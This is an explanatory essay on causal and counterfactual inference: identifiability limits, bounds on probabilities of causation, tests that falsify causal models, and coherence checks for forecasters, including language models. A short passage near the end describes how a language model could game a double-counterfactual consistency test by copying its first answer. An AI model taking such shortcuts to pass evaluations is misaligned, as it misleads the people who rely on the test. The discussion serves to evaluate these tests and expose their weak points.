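The four rows are equally likely, so each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both models, and no number of observations favours either model. Experiments can't distinguish them either. Y is 1 half the time in both models whether X is forced to be 0 or 1, and forcing Y to take some value has no effect on X in either.

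Suppose that X = 1 and Y = 1, and ask whether Y would still have been 1 had X been 0. In model A, U must have been 1, so Y would have been 1. In model B, U must have been 0, so Y would have been 0. The models give opposite answers with certainty, yet two forecasters who relied on them would agree about everything anyone could observe and would get identical scores.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a medical example. In an imaginary randomized trial, average health is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and about 9.7 at a dose of 6, and patients vary around the average to the same extent at both doses. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored only 5. In one model, whatever lowered her score would have lowered it equally at a dose of 6, and she would have scored 6.9. In the other, patients who do unusually badly at doses below 5 do unusually well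 above it, and she would have scored 12.6. Both models fit the trial perfectly, so although most people would find the first more believable, they would be relying on what they know about patients in general. De Lara calls the choice between the models arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which shows that such cases are normal. For almost every structural causal model, even unlimited observations do not determine the effects of every intervention, and even a complete set of experiments does not determine every counterfactual. "Almost every" here means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

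*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds that, without further assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all interventions. Experiments can occasionally determine all the counterfactuals, for instance if nothing in the system is left to chance. If everybody recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it, we know what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

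The theorem is about what follows from data alone. Researchers who also know part of the causal structure can often answer questions at a higher level. In the kidney stone example, knowing that stone size was the only common cause was enough to correct the success rates. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) shows exactly when the answer to a causal or counterfactual question can be computed from lower-level information and an assumed causal structure. The answer then depends on that structure as much as on the data.

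### The range that remains

Data can limit the possible answers to a counterfactual question even when they cannot determine the answer. Suppose that in a randomized trial 70% of patients recover with a drug (p1 = 0.7) and 40% recover without it (p0 = 0.4). The counterfactual question is how many patients recover *because* of the drug, meaning they would recover with it but not without it. For these patients, the drug is both necessary and sufficient for recovery.

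Their share cannot exceed 0.7, because they all recover with the drug. It cannot exceed 0.6 either, because none of them recover without it. And it must be at least 0.3, because the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.3 and only these patients can account for the rise. In general,

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the trial alone cannot narrow this range. If the share is 0.3, the drug harms nobody, but if it is 0.6, the drug keeps another 30% of patients ill who would have recovered without it.

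Courts ask how likely it is that someone who took a substance and fell ill would otherwise have stayed well. Tian and Pearl call this the *probability of necessity*. If 70% of exposed people and 40% of unexposed people fall ill, and exposure was random, this probability lies between 0.3/0.7 and 0.6/0.7, or 43% and 86%. Many courts have held a defendant responsible if exposure at least doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then at least one half. This rule is cautious about assigning responsibility. In this example, the risk rises by a factor of only 1.75, so the claimant would lose, even though the probability of necessity could be as high as 86%.

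Records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the range further. Suppose that outside the drug trial, half of all patients choose to take the drug. Out of every 100 patients, 45 of the 50 takers recover, and so do 15 of the 50 non-takers. We know from the trial that 40 in 100 would recover if nobody took the drug. The non-takers account for 15 of these, so 25 of the takers would have recovered anyway. Since 45 takers recovered, at least 20 of them recovered only because of the drug. At most 25 did, because only 25 of the 50 takers would have stayed ill without it. So for a taker who recovered, the probability that the drug was necessary is between 44% and 56%, a narrower range than either the trial or the records could have given alone.

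To get an exact figure, researchers usually assume *monotonicity*, here meaning that the drug never prevents a recovery. The share who recover because of the drug is then p1 − p0, or 0.3. Data can sometimes refute this assumption. Under monotonicity, the recovery rate outside the trial cannot exceed 70%, whichever treatments people choose, so a rate of 75% would show that the drug prevents some recoveries or that the trial drew on a different population. A rate of 60% would be compatible with monotonicity but would not establish it. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) derives efficient estimates under monotonicity, and separately under an assumption of conditional independence, and notes that both assumptions may fail in practice.

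A less risky approach is to add smaller pieces of knowledge and accept a range. Suppose the 70% and 40% recovery rates are averages over equal numbers of men and women. Men recover 90% of the time with the drug and 10% without it, and women 50% with it and 70% without it. The drug must then be necessary and sufficient for recovery in 80–90% of the men and at most 30% of the women, which narrows the overall range from 30–60% to 40–60%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) generalises this idea to cases where researchers know only part of the causal structure.

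### Assumptions about two worlds at once

Some researchers make stronger assumptions so that they can predict an outcome for one person. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, asks what outcome an untreated patient called Alex would have had with treatment. The method requires a value for ρ, the correlation between the treated and untreated outcomes of people who look alike in the records. Assuming a value for ρ is a *cross-world assumption*, because one of each person's two outcomes always belongs to a world that did not happen.

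Suppose that patients like Alex have an average blood pressure of 150 without treatment and 140 with it, and that in both cases nine in ten fall within 20 points of the average. Alex was not treated and measured 170. If ρ is 0, his high reading gives no information about what his blood pressure would have been with treatment, so the prediction is 140, give or take 20. If ρ is 1, he would have been 20 points above average in either case, so the prediction is exactly 160. If ρ is 0.6, the prediction is 140 + 0.6 × 20 = 152, and the margin shrinks to 20 × √(1 − ρ²) = 16 points. Bodik points out that many existing methods implicitly assume a ρ of 0 or 1.

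A positive ρ is often plausible, because somebody with a naturally strong heart will tend to do well with or without a drug. Richer measurements on some of the patients can also narrow the range of possible values. In one dataset on twins, they narrowed it to between 0.5 and 0.7. When such measurements are unavailable, Bodik recommends trying a range of values and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Even the correct ρ is not enough, because the two outcomes can be related in different ways and still have the same correlation. The method therefore also assumes a particular form for the relationship.

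In the two-coin example, the cross-world correlation is 1 in model A and −1 in model B. Rejecting B as far-fetched means making a cross-world assumption, perhaps a sensible one. But nobody can check the resulting intervals in the usual way, by counting how often they contain the true value. We can be 90% confident in a 90% interval for Alex only if the assumed cross-world relationship is right.

### Whether there is anything to be right about

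So far we have supposed that Alex would have had some definite outcome with treatment. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such facts exist. Lewis and Stalnaker both judged such claims by the possible worlds most like ours in which the condition holds. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair coin. On Lewis's account, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails, because it lands heads in some of the closest worlds and tails in others. On Stalnaker's account, it would have landed one way or the other, but there may be no fact about which.

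The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most counterfactuals are false. If physics leaves anything to chance, a glass I let go of might not fall, though the probability of that is tiny. Then it is not true that the glass *would* fall, only that it would very probably fall. A common reply is that ordinary speakers are right to ignore such remote possibilities. Forecasters can accept Hájek's point with little difficulty because they already state probabilities.

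Philip Dawid is the leading sceptic of counterfactuals among statisticians. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he objects that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test the assumptions people make about them, although conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action. A patient deciding whether to take aspirin needs to know how likely relief is with it and without it. A randomized trial can estimate both probabilities without any claim about how one person's two outcomes are related. The journal published the article with seven comments and a rejoinder. Dawid (2022) was still defending the approach in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, where he joked about how little influence his advocacy had had.

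*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) explains that Judea Pearl treats chance in a causal model as a sign of missing detail. On his view, if we knew enough about a patient's body, history and state of mind, the equations would determine her outcome under either treatment, so the counterfactual question has an answer even if we cannot find it. Dawid doubts that these extra details always exist. De Lara accepts that many counterfactuals are untestable, but replies to Dawid that people cannot do without them, because legal and moral ideas such as harm, credit and fairness to an individual rely on them. For example, a forecast of what Lipitor does to future patients would not settle the dispute over whether it gave Juanita diabetes.

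Beckers proposes a compromise. If a model includes every real cause and some chance still remains, no hidden fact links a person's two outcomes, so we should treat them as independent. For the two coins, the answer then depends on whether U exists. If there is a second coin, model A or model B is correct, and Y would definitely have been 1 or definitely have been 0. If Y is pure chance, the probability that it would have been 1 is one half, whatever Y actually was. Beckers notes that complete models are hard to obtain, but that people may have them for systems they built, such as computer programs.

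Dawid's argument is strongest for decisions about the future, where a decision-maker doesn't need the counterfactual. It is weaker for blame, where he offers no substitute that would let a court avoid the counterfactual question. Even if Pearl is right that there is a hidden fact, the trial data only narrow the answer to a range.

### How data can refute a model

A causal model usually rules out some patterns in the data, so researchers can test it by looking for those patterns. Suppose that in a model, mask mandates affect deaths only by changing how many people wear masks, and nothing else links the three. Among regions where equally many people wear masks, those with and without mandates should then have the same death rates, apart from chance. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong.

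*On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) shows that models with hidden common causes can have testable consequences even though they may imply no such independence. Suppose a lottery decides who is offered a drug, and people are free to ignore the result. The model allows hidden factors to affect both who takes the drug and who recovers, but assumes the lottery affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug. Economists call the lottery an *instrumental variable*.

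Suppose that 70% of the people who lose the lottery go without the drug and recover, while 50% of those who win go without it and stay ill. Because the lottery is random, 70% of the whole population would go without the drug and recover if they lost. Under the model, winning makes no difference to a person who doesn't take the drug, so none of this 70% could go without the drug and stay ill if they won. Everyone who would go without it and stay ill after winning must therefore come from the remaining 30%, yet they make up 50% of the population. So the model is false, and the lottery must affect recovery in some way other than through the drug, perhaps because losing changes how people look after themselves.

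The general rule is called the *instrumental inequality*. For each treatment choice, we find the highest rate at which it occurs together with each outcome under any lottery result, and these rates must not add up to more than 1. *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) notes that if the lottery, the treatment and the outcome each have two possible values, this rule captures everything the model implies about the data. With three lottery results, the rule misses some violations, and if the treatment can take any value on a continuous scale, the model fits any data.

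Other methods test the *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Some researchers use a program to infer graphs from data on overlapping sets of variables, then check whether the graphs agree. Others hide some pairs of variables and check whether the graph correctly predicts how they are related. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents a test that can work with a single unusual event. It relies on the principle that a mildly unusual cause rarely produces an extremely unusual effect.

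Suppose a company's engineers think that a network fault slowed its database, which in turn slowed its website. On the day of the fault, the database was slower than on nine days in ten, but the website was slower than on 9,999 days in 10,000. If the database were the website's only cause, so large a jump would have a probability of roughly 10/10,000, or one in a thousand. If the engineers checked five such links and this was the largest jump, the extra chances of finding one raise the probability to about one in 200, which is still strong evidence against their causal graph. The test requires them to know where the trouble started, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have started. It mainly detects errors that make an effect look more extreme than its supposed causes, so a wrong graph can pass.

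Researchers can refute more models with experiments than with observed data alone, provided they agree beforehand on what counts as the right experiment. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give an imaginary example of what can happen otherwise. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will stay the same. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed. Sofia replies that he must have interfered with A as well, and asks him to try again. On his third attempt A stays the same, and she accepts this as proof that she was right. Her rule treats any experiment in which A changes as done incorrectly, so no result could count against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule of this kind, every model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every experiment. Scientists usually avoid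 this problem because their protocols specify what to do to B, regardless of what happens to A.

### Finding errors in a simulated patient

A *digital twin* is a simulation of a real system, such as a patient's body, that people use to predict how the system will respond to different actions. Hospital records cannot prove a twin correct unless researchers assume there are no hidden common causes. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) therefore look for predictions that must be wrong regardless of any hidden causes.

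The basic idea comes from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 60% of patients received a certain dose and 80% of them recovered. The other 40% did not receive that dose, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered if they had. So if everyone had received the dose, the recovery rate would have been between 48% and 88%. A twin that predicts 95% is therefore wrong, while one that predicts 50% may be right or wrong. The range is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive the dose. If only 2% received it, the range covers 98 percentage points and the data can rule out hardly any predictions, and if nobody received it, they can rule out none.

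For treatments that unfold over several steps, Cornish and colleagues derive ranges that account for patients' condition during treatment. These are often narrower, because doctors' choices vary less among patients in a similar state. They tested Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared 14 quantities, such as heart rate and skin temperature, over the first four hours of treatment under different sequences of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They capped extreme values of each quantity to keep the ranges finite.

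They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each stating that the twin's average was not too low, or not too high, in some situation. After a strict correction for the number of tests, they found errors in 10 of the 14 quantities. For example, Pulse's average blood chloride levels were too low and its sodium levels were too high. With the extra detail, 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride failed, but with Manski's original ranges only one of 46 did.

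Comparing the simulator's output directly with the records would have been misleading, because the patients who received a given treatment were not typical and an accurate simulator need not match their results. In one case the output was close to the records but the test showed an error, and in another it was further away but the simulator could still have been right. The four quantities that passed the test may still be wrong, and the test assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records.

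### Certificates of agreement

Another approach is to check whether the models that fit the data make different predictions about anything that matters. If they all predict the same result for a planned intervention, there is no need to know which model is right. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. They find an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly. They repeat this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for all permitted interventions up to some limit on cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the results of all those interventions, including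 the ones nobody tried.

More observations cannot show which of two causal models is right if both fit every observation that could ever arise. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two such models disagree about 20% of interventions, any method that learns only from observations will, in the worst case, be wrong about at least 10% of all interventions on average.

The researchers tried the procedure on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour was linked to the digit's size. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit, however, the networks' answers differed from the correct answers for the digits' shapes 26% of the time, the same rate as answers based on ink colour. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image. Unlike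 a doctor with a patient, the researchers could test a network on the same image repeatedly, changing one thing each time and keeping everything else fixed.

A certificate's reliability depends on the list of candidates. In one experiment, every candidate included an internal step that the network bypassed. The procedure still issued certificates about that step, with no sign that anything was wrong. Spot checks with twenty randomly chosen extra interventions refuted 69% of these false certificates.

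### Validating medical predictions by reweighting

Doctors increasingly use models that predict a patient's risk under each of several treatments. To test a model's predictions for treated patients, researchers would ideally treat everyone and record the outcomes. Usually they only have records of patients whom doctors chose to treat, and these patients may be sicker than average.

*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) describes how to correct for this by giving more weight to treated patients of a kind that doctors seldom treat. Suppose there are 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and doctors treated 20 of the mild ones and 80 of the severe ones. Each treated mild patient then counts as five patients and each treated severe patient as 1.25, so each group counts as 100. These are the same inverse-probability weights used when decision-makers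 choose by lottery, but here researchers must estimate the probabilities from the records. If the model's average squared error is 0.3 for mild cases and 0.1 for severe ones, its unweighted error among treated patients is 0.14. Its weighted error is 0.2, which estimates what the error would be if everyone were treated.

Reweighting can reverse a comparison between models, as van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven show in *ipeval*. They simulated a treatment that lowers the risk of a bad outcome but that doctors give mostly to patients already at high risk. In a naive model that ignored this, the treatment appeared harmful, so a doctor who followed the model would treat nobody. A second model corrected for it. The table gives both models' Brier scores on 10,000 new simulated patients. Lower scores are better.

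| Test | Naive model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients as doctors treated them | 0.197 | 0.208 |
| Reweighted, as if nobody were treated | 0.208 | 0.194 |
| Reweighted, as if everybody were treated | 0.208 | 0.196 |

The naive model did better on the ordinary test, because it predicted well what happens when doctors keep choosing as they did before, but it did worse on both tests that matter for deciding whom to treat.

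To use the weights, researchers must assume *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. They cannot confirm this from the records alone. A doctor may have withheld treatment because a patient looked frail, without writing that down. In the simulation, van Egeraat and colleagues knew the one factor that mattered and included it. If the records had lacked it, every treated patient would have had the same weight, and the naive model would again have ranked first.

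Boyer and colleagues describe a more robust method that combines an estimate of each patient's chance of treatment with an estimate of the model's error for patients of that kind. It gives the right answer in large samples if either estimate is right, but it still requires that every confounder was recorded and that every kind of patient had some chance of treatment. If doctors never treated patients over 90, the records contain no treated patients of that age to give extra weight to, so a prediction about treating them remains untested.

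## How checks for coherence between related answers work

If no government has ever adopted a policy, there are no records to reweight, but we can still compare a forecaster's answers to related questions. Suppose she estimates how likely the policy is to succeed if the government adopts it, how likely the government is to adopt it, and how likely it is that both will happen. The third probability should equal the product of the first two, so anyone can check whether her answers are consistent.

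The check relies on a theorem that goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). The theorem treats each stated probability as the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. By the theorem, a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Philosophers call such a combination a *Dutch book*.

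Half of the theorem is easy to see. If one probability distribution could produce all the prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. The other half is that every incoherent set of answers has a Dutch book, which makes the check thorough. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a set of answers passes, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

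The guaranteed profit from a Dutch book measures how badly the answers conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether a Dutch book also proves that someone is irrational, but the objections matter little here because nobody has to place the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the person could simply refuse to bet, and that the prices that guarantee her a loss would guarantee her a gain if the bets were reversed.

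### Turning the theorem into a procedure

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, apply the theorem in three steps. They choose events with known logical relations and list every way the events could turn out together. They ask a language model for the probability of each event in a separate conversation, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Then they compute the arbitrage profit:

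arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor buys bᵢ tickets on event i, or sells them if bᵢ is negative. She chooses the bets that make her worst-case profit as large as possible. The limit of one ticket in total keeps the profit finite. Her problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly if the list of outcomes is not too long.

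In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, the model predicted a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. It put 40% on a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% on a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% on a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and she keeps a third of the gap, or about 1.1 cents.

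The arbitrage profit is also the distance between the answers and coherence, meaning the smallest amount e such that changing each answer by at most e can make them coherent. In the example, we can raise the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 1.1 percentage points and lower that of the wide one by 1.1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof. A bettor chooses the bets, and an opponent chooses a coherent distribution to minimize her expected profit. By a standard theorem about such games, her expected profit is the same whoever chooses first. If the opponent does, the bettor stakes everything on the answer furthest from the chosen distribution, so her expected profit is the largest gap between an answer and that distribution. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that minimizes this largest gap, which is then e.

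Checking all the answers together can expose conflicts that smaller checks miss. Suppose three judges will each vote yes or no, and a forecaster puts 80% on each pair of judges disagreeing. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not. With only two ways to vote, at least one pair must agree. At most two pairs can disagree, so the three probabilities can add up to no more than 200%, and hers add up to 240%. If she pays 80 cents for a ticket on each pair that returns $1 if the pair disagrees, the seller collects $2.40 and pays out at most $2.

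Full coherence is hard to check because the number of possible outcomes grows quickly as events are added. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events can turn out in more than a million ways. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of events, but small groups of answers remain easy to check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use ten such small checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, one requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, and another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same answer.

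Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate than they could be. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. Suppose someone puts 60% on rain and 60% on no rain. Her two Brier scores, where lower is better, add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Forecasting 50% for both would have lowered the total to 0.50 in either case, though 50% may still be a poor forecast.

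### Checks on conditional answers

For a conditional forecast, the basic check is

P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B).

Suppose a forecaster says that P(A) = 0.4, P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.3. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that P(A and B) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A bettor can profit by buying a ticket on B that is refunded if A doesn't happen, selling a ticket on "A and B", and buying half a ticket on A.

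| Outcome | Called-off bet on B, bought for $0.50 | "A and B", sold for $0.30 | Half a ticket on A, bought for $0.20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.50 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| A without B | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Not A | 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

She gains 10 cents in every outcome, which is the gap between 0.3 and 0.2. If the product had been the larger number, she would have reversed all the bets. She trades two and a half tickets in this example, so her profit is 4 cents per ticket.

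A coherence check links the forecast of B given A, which may never be scored, to the forecasts of "A" and "A and B", which will be. If A doesn't happen, the conditional question is void, but the other two resolve as "no" and are scored. If those two probabilities are right and all three are coherent, meaning that P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), then P(B|A) must also be right, provided that A has some chance of occurring.

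When A is unlikely, even a large inconsistency in P(B|A) gives the bettor little to exploit. P(A and B) and P(A) × P(B|A) both lie between zero and P(A), so they can't differ by more than P(A). Suppose A has a 2% chance, and the forecaster gives a 90% chance to B given A but a 0.2% chance to "A and B", which implies a 10% chance of B given A. The two figures for the conditional differ by 80 percentage points, but the bettor can exploit a gap of only 1.6 cents on a bet that pays $1.

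The same rule extends to longer chains. For three events,

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = P(A and B and C).

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 50% chance of getting through committee, a 60% chance of then passing in parliament, and a 50% chance of then getting the president's signature. She should put 15% on all three happening. If she instead says 30%, her estimates conflict, even though the estimate for each step may look reasonable on its own.

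Another check treats the overall probability of A as a weighted average:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × (1 − P(B)).

Even if we don't know P(B), P(A) must lie between the forecasts for A given B and A given not B. But errors in those two forecasts can cancel. Suppose a mask mandate has a 20% chance, and the forecaster believes deaths will pass the threshold with probability 60% if there is a mandate and 40% if there is not. Weighted by the chance of a mandate, these average to 44%, which should match her overall forecast for deaths. If she reports 80% and 35% instead, the average is still 44%, so she passes the check. Asking for the probability of both a mandate and deaths above the threshold would expose the change if she gave her true belief, 12%, because her reports imply 16%. She could avoid detection by answering 16%.

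### Allowing for noise

A coherence check needs some tolerance, because a forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next has not necessarily made a serious mistake. Paleka and colleagues use two measures that increase gradually as answers conflict more.

Their first measure is also a guaranteed profit, but it limits the profit in a different way from Andrews and Sarkar's. In place of a cap on the number of tickets, it assumes a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p earns log p − log f if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it does not. A called-off bet earns nothing. For the basic conditional check, the guaranteed profit is

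−2 log( √(rs) + √((1 − r)(1 − s)) ),

where r is P(A) × P(B|A), s is P(A and B), and the logarithms are natural. In the worked example, r is 0.2 and s is 0.3, so the profit is about 0.013. The calculation also gives a corrected set of answers: 43.5% for A, 56.7% for B given A and 24.7% for both. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the profit from somebody who puts 50% on an event and 60% on its opposite.

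The second measure tests whether random sampling could explain the conflict. Imagine a coherent forecaster who simulates the future 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happens. With probabilities like those in the worked example, sampling noise would give the gap between r and s a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, so the actual gap of 10 points is about 3.6 standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues set the limit at 2.58 standard deviations, which this imaginary forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. They chose the figure of 400 to set how strict the test is, and did not estimate it from any forecaster's real noise.

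The table compares the measures on four sets of answers.

| Answers | Arbitrage profit per ticket | Profit in the logarithmic market (limit 0.01) | Standard deviations of sampling noise (limit 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event 50%, its opposite 60% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 2.9 |
| An event 89%, its opposite 1% | 0.050 | 0.057 | 6.1 |
| A 40%, B given A 50%, both 30% | 0.040 | 0.013 | 3.6 |
| A 2%, B given A 90%, both 0.2% | 0.006 | 0.008 | 2.3 |

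In each of the first two rows, the answers' total is ten points off 100%. The arbitrage profit per ticket is the same, but the second row is much worse by the other two measures, which seems right because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

In the last row, the example with the unlikely condition, the answers imply both 90% and 10% for the same conditional probability, yet they pass both of Paleka and colleagues' tests. A stricter limit would catch this conflict but would also flag more harmless noise.

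### Extending the check to interventions

So far the checks apply to P(B|A), which may reflect confounding. An interventional forecast has to fit the forecaster's other answers too, but more loosely:

P(X and Y) ≤ P(Y|do(X)) ≤ P(X and Y) + 1 − P(X).

The bounds appear in Tian and Pearl. They come from applying the reasoning behind Manski's ranges to a forecaster's own probabilities, with the probability that X does not happen replacing the share of patients who did not receive a dose. The bounds depend on the assumption that X has the same effects when someone imposes it as when it happens on its own.

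The check is weakest for the policies that are least likely to be tried, because the interval in which the interventional forecast must lie is 1 − P(X) wide. Suppose P(Y|X) is 50%. If P(X) is 80%, the interventional forecast must lie between 40% and 60%. If P(X) is 5%, it can be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%.

We can also include these bounds in a linear program. Tian and Pearl divide the possibilities into eight cases, according to whether X occurs, whether Y would happen with X, and whether Y would happen without it. The interventional forecast is the total probability of the cases in which Y would happen with X. As before, we can then compute the distance, which is the smallest change that would make all the answers compatible. The betting interpretation no longer applies, because nobody could settle a bet on what would have happened with X when X did not occur.

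The bounds cannot show whether the forecaster has the direction of an effect right. Suppose again that X has a 5% chance and P(Y|X) is 50%, and that the overall chance of Y is 40%. Then P(Y|do(X)) lies between 2.5% and 97.5%, and the chance of Y if someone prevented X lies between 37.5% and 42.5%. So X could lower the chance of Y by up to 40 percentage points or raise it by up to 60. The range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and includes zero, whatever the forecaster's other answers are.

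If she states causal assumptions, we can check more. If she says that X never prevents Y, the lower bound on her interventional forecast rises from P(X and Y) to P(Y), or from 2.5% to 40% in this example. If she says that nothing affects both X and Y, and that Y does not affect X, her interventional forecast must equal her conditional one. If she names a single common cause, as with kidney stone size, her interventional forecast must equal the corresponding weighted average. A failed check shows that her answers conflict with her assumptions, which may be wrong.

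### Changing something and changing it back

Counterfactual answers must also fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives a mandate a 50% chance of passing and says that, if it doesn't pass, deaths have a 40% chance of exceeding the threshold. She also says that, if it does pass, there is an 80% chance that deaths would have exceeded the threshold without it. Her forecast for a world in which someone blocks the mandate must then be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. If the mandate passes and takes effect, neither the 80% nor the 60% can be scored, so she could raise or lower both together without creating a conflict.

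Judea Pearl and other researchers have stated the general rules as axioms. *Effectiveness* requires that if we set a variable to some value, it takes that value. *Composition* requires that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For example, if the mandate passed and deaths exceeded the threshold, the probability that deaths would have exceeded it with the mandate must be 100%. *Reversibility* rules out feedback loops that allow more than one solution, and in systems without loops it follows from composition, as *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) explains.

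*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems showing that the three axioms are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. These theorems play a similar role to de Finetti's theorem. If a complete set of counterfactual answers obeys the axioms, some causal model could have produced it, but that model may not be the right one.

Researchers have turned the axioms into tests for programs that generate altered images, such as a handwritten digit with a thicker stroke. There is usually no real image of the same digit with a thicker stroke to compare with the result. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes a measurement for each axiom. The composition test sets the stroke to the thickness it already has and measures how much the image changes. The reversibility test thickens the stroke,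 thins it again, and measures how closely the result matches the original. Repeating the edits in either test several times makes small errors easier to see. The effectiveness test uses a second program to estimate the new thickness from the altered image, so its result is only as reliable as that program.

Let F(x, a, a′) be the program's version of image x after changing the thickness from a to a′. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures composition by comparing x with F(x, a, a), pixel by pixel. For reversibility, it compares x with F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a).

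*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original image gets perfect scores on composition and reversibility. Such a program is useless for counterfactuals, but only the effectiveness check detects this. A program that makes bolder changes, however, tends to have more trouble restoring the original. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* suggests also comparing the result of making several changes one at a time with the result of making them all at once.

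In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models and call it *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and answers a third time with the fact restored. It passes if the first and third answers match. For example, a model asked how many pens are in six boxes of four might answer 24, then 32 when the number of boxes changes to eight, then 24 again when it returns to six.

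The middle answer is the counterfactual one, and the test does not compare it with anything. A model could say 24, 50 and 24 and pass. It would also pass if it wrongly said 25 both times for six boxes. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to measure causal reasoning separately from accuracy. They argue that the third answer depends on the second, so a poor second answer should lead to errors in the third. But in their standard version, the model writes all three answers in one response and can copy the first answer as the third. They warn that a model trained to pass could learn this shortcut. Asking the questions separately, with only the previous answer carried forward, removes the model's direct access to the first answer but takes more computing time.

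Even a perfect test of this kind could not distinguish between the two coin models described earlier, which give opposite answers about what Y would have been. Both models satisfy all three axioms, and in both, changing X back restores the original Y.

### How to read a pass or a failure

A coherent forecaster may fail a check if the questions aren't related in the way the check assumes. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write related questions and to reject sets that did not fit the intended logic. One question in their collection asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, and its detailed rules require at least one person to leave the spacecraft and walk on the surface. If the paired question asked only whether SpaceX would fail to land anyone, both could resolve as "no" because people could land without walking on the surface. A coherent forecaster's probabilities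 for the two questions would then add up to less than 100%.

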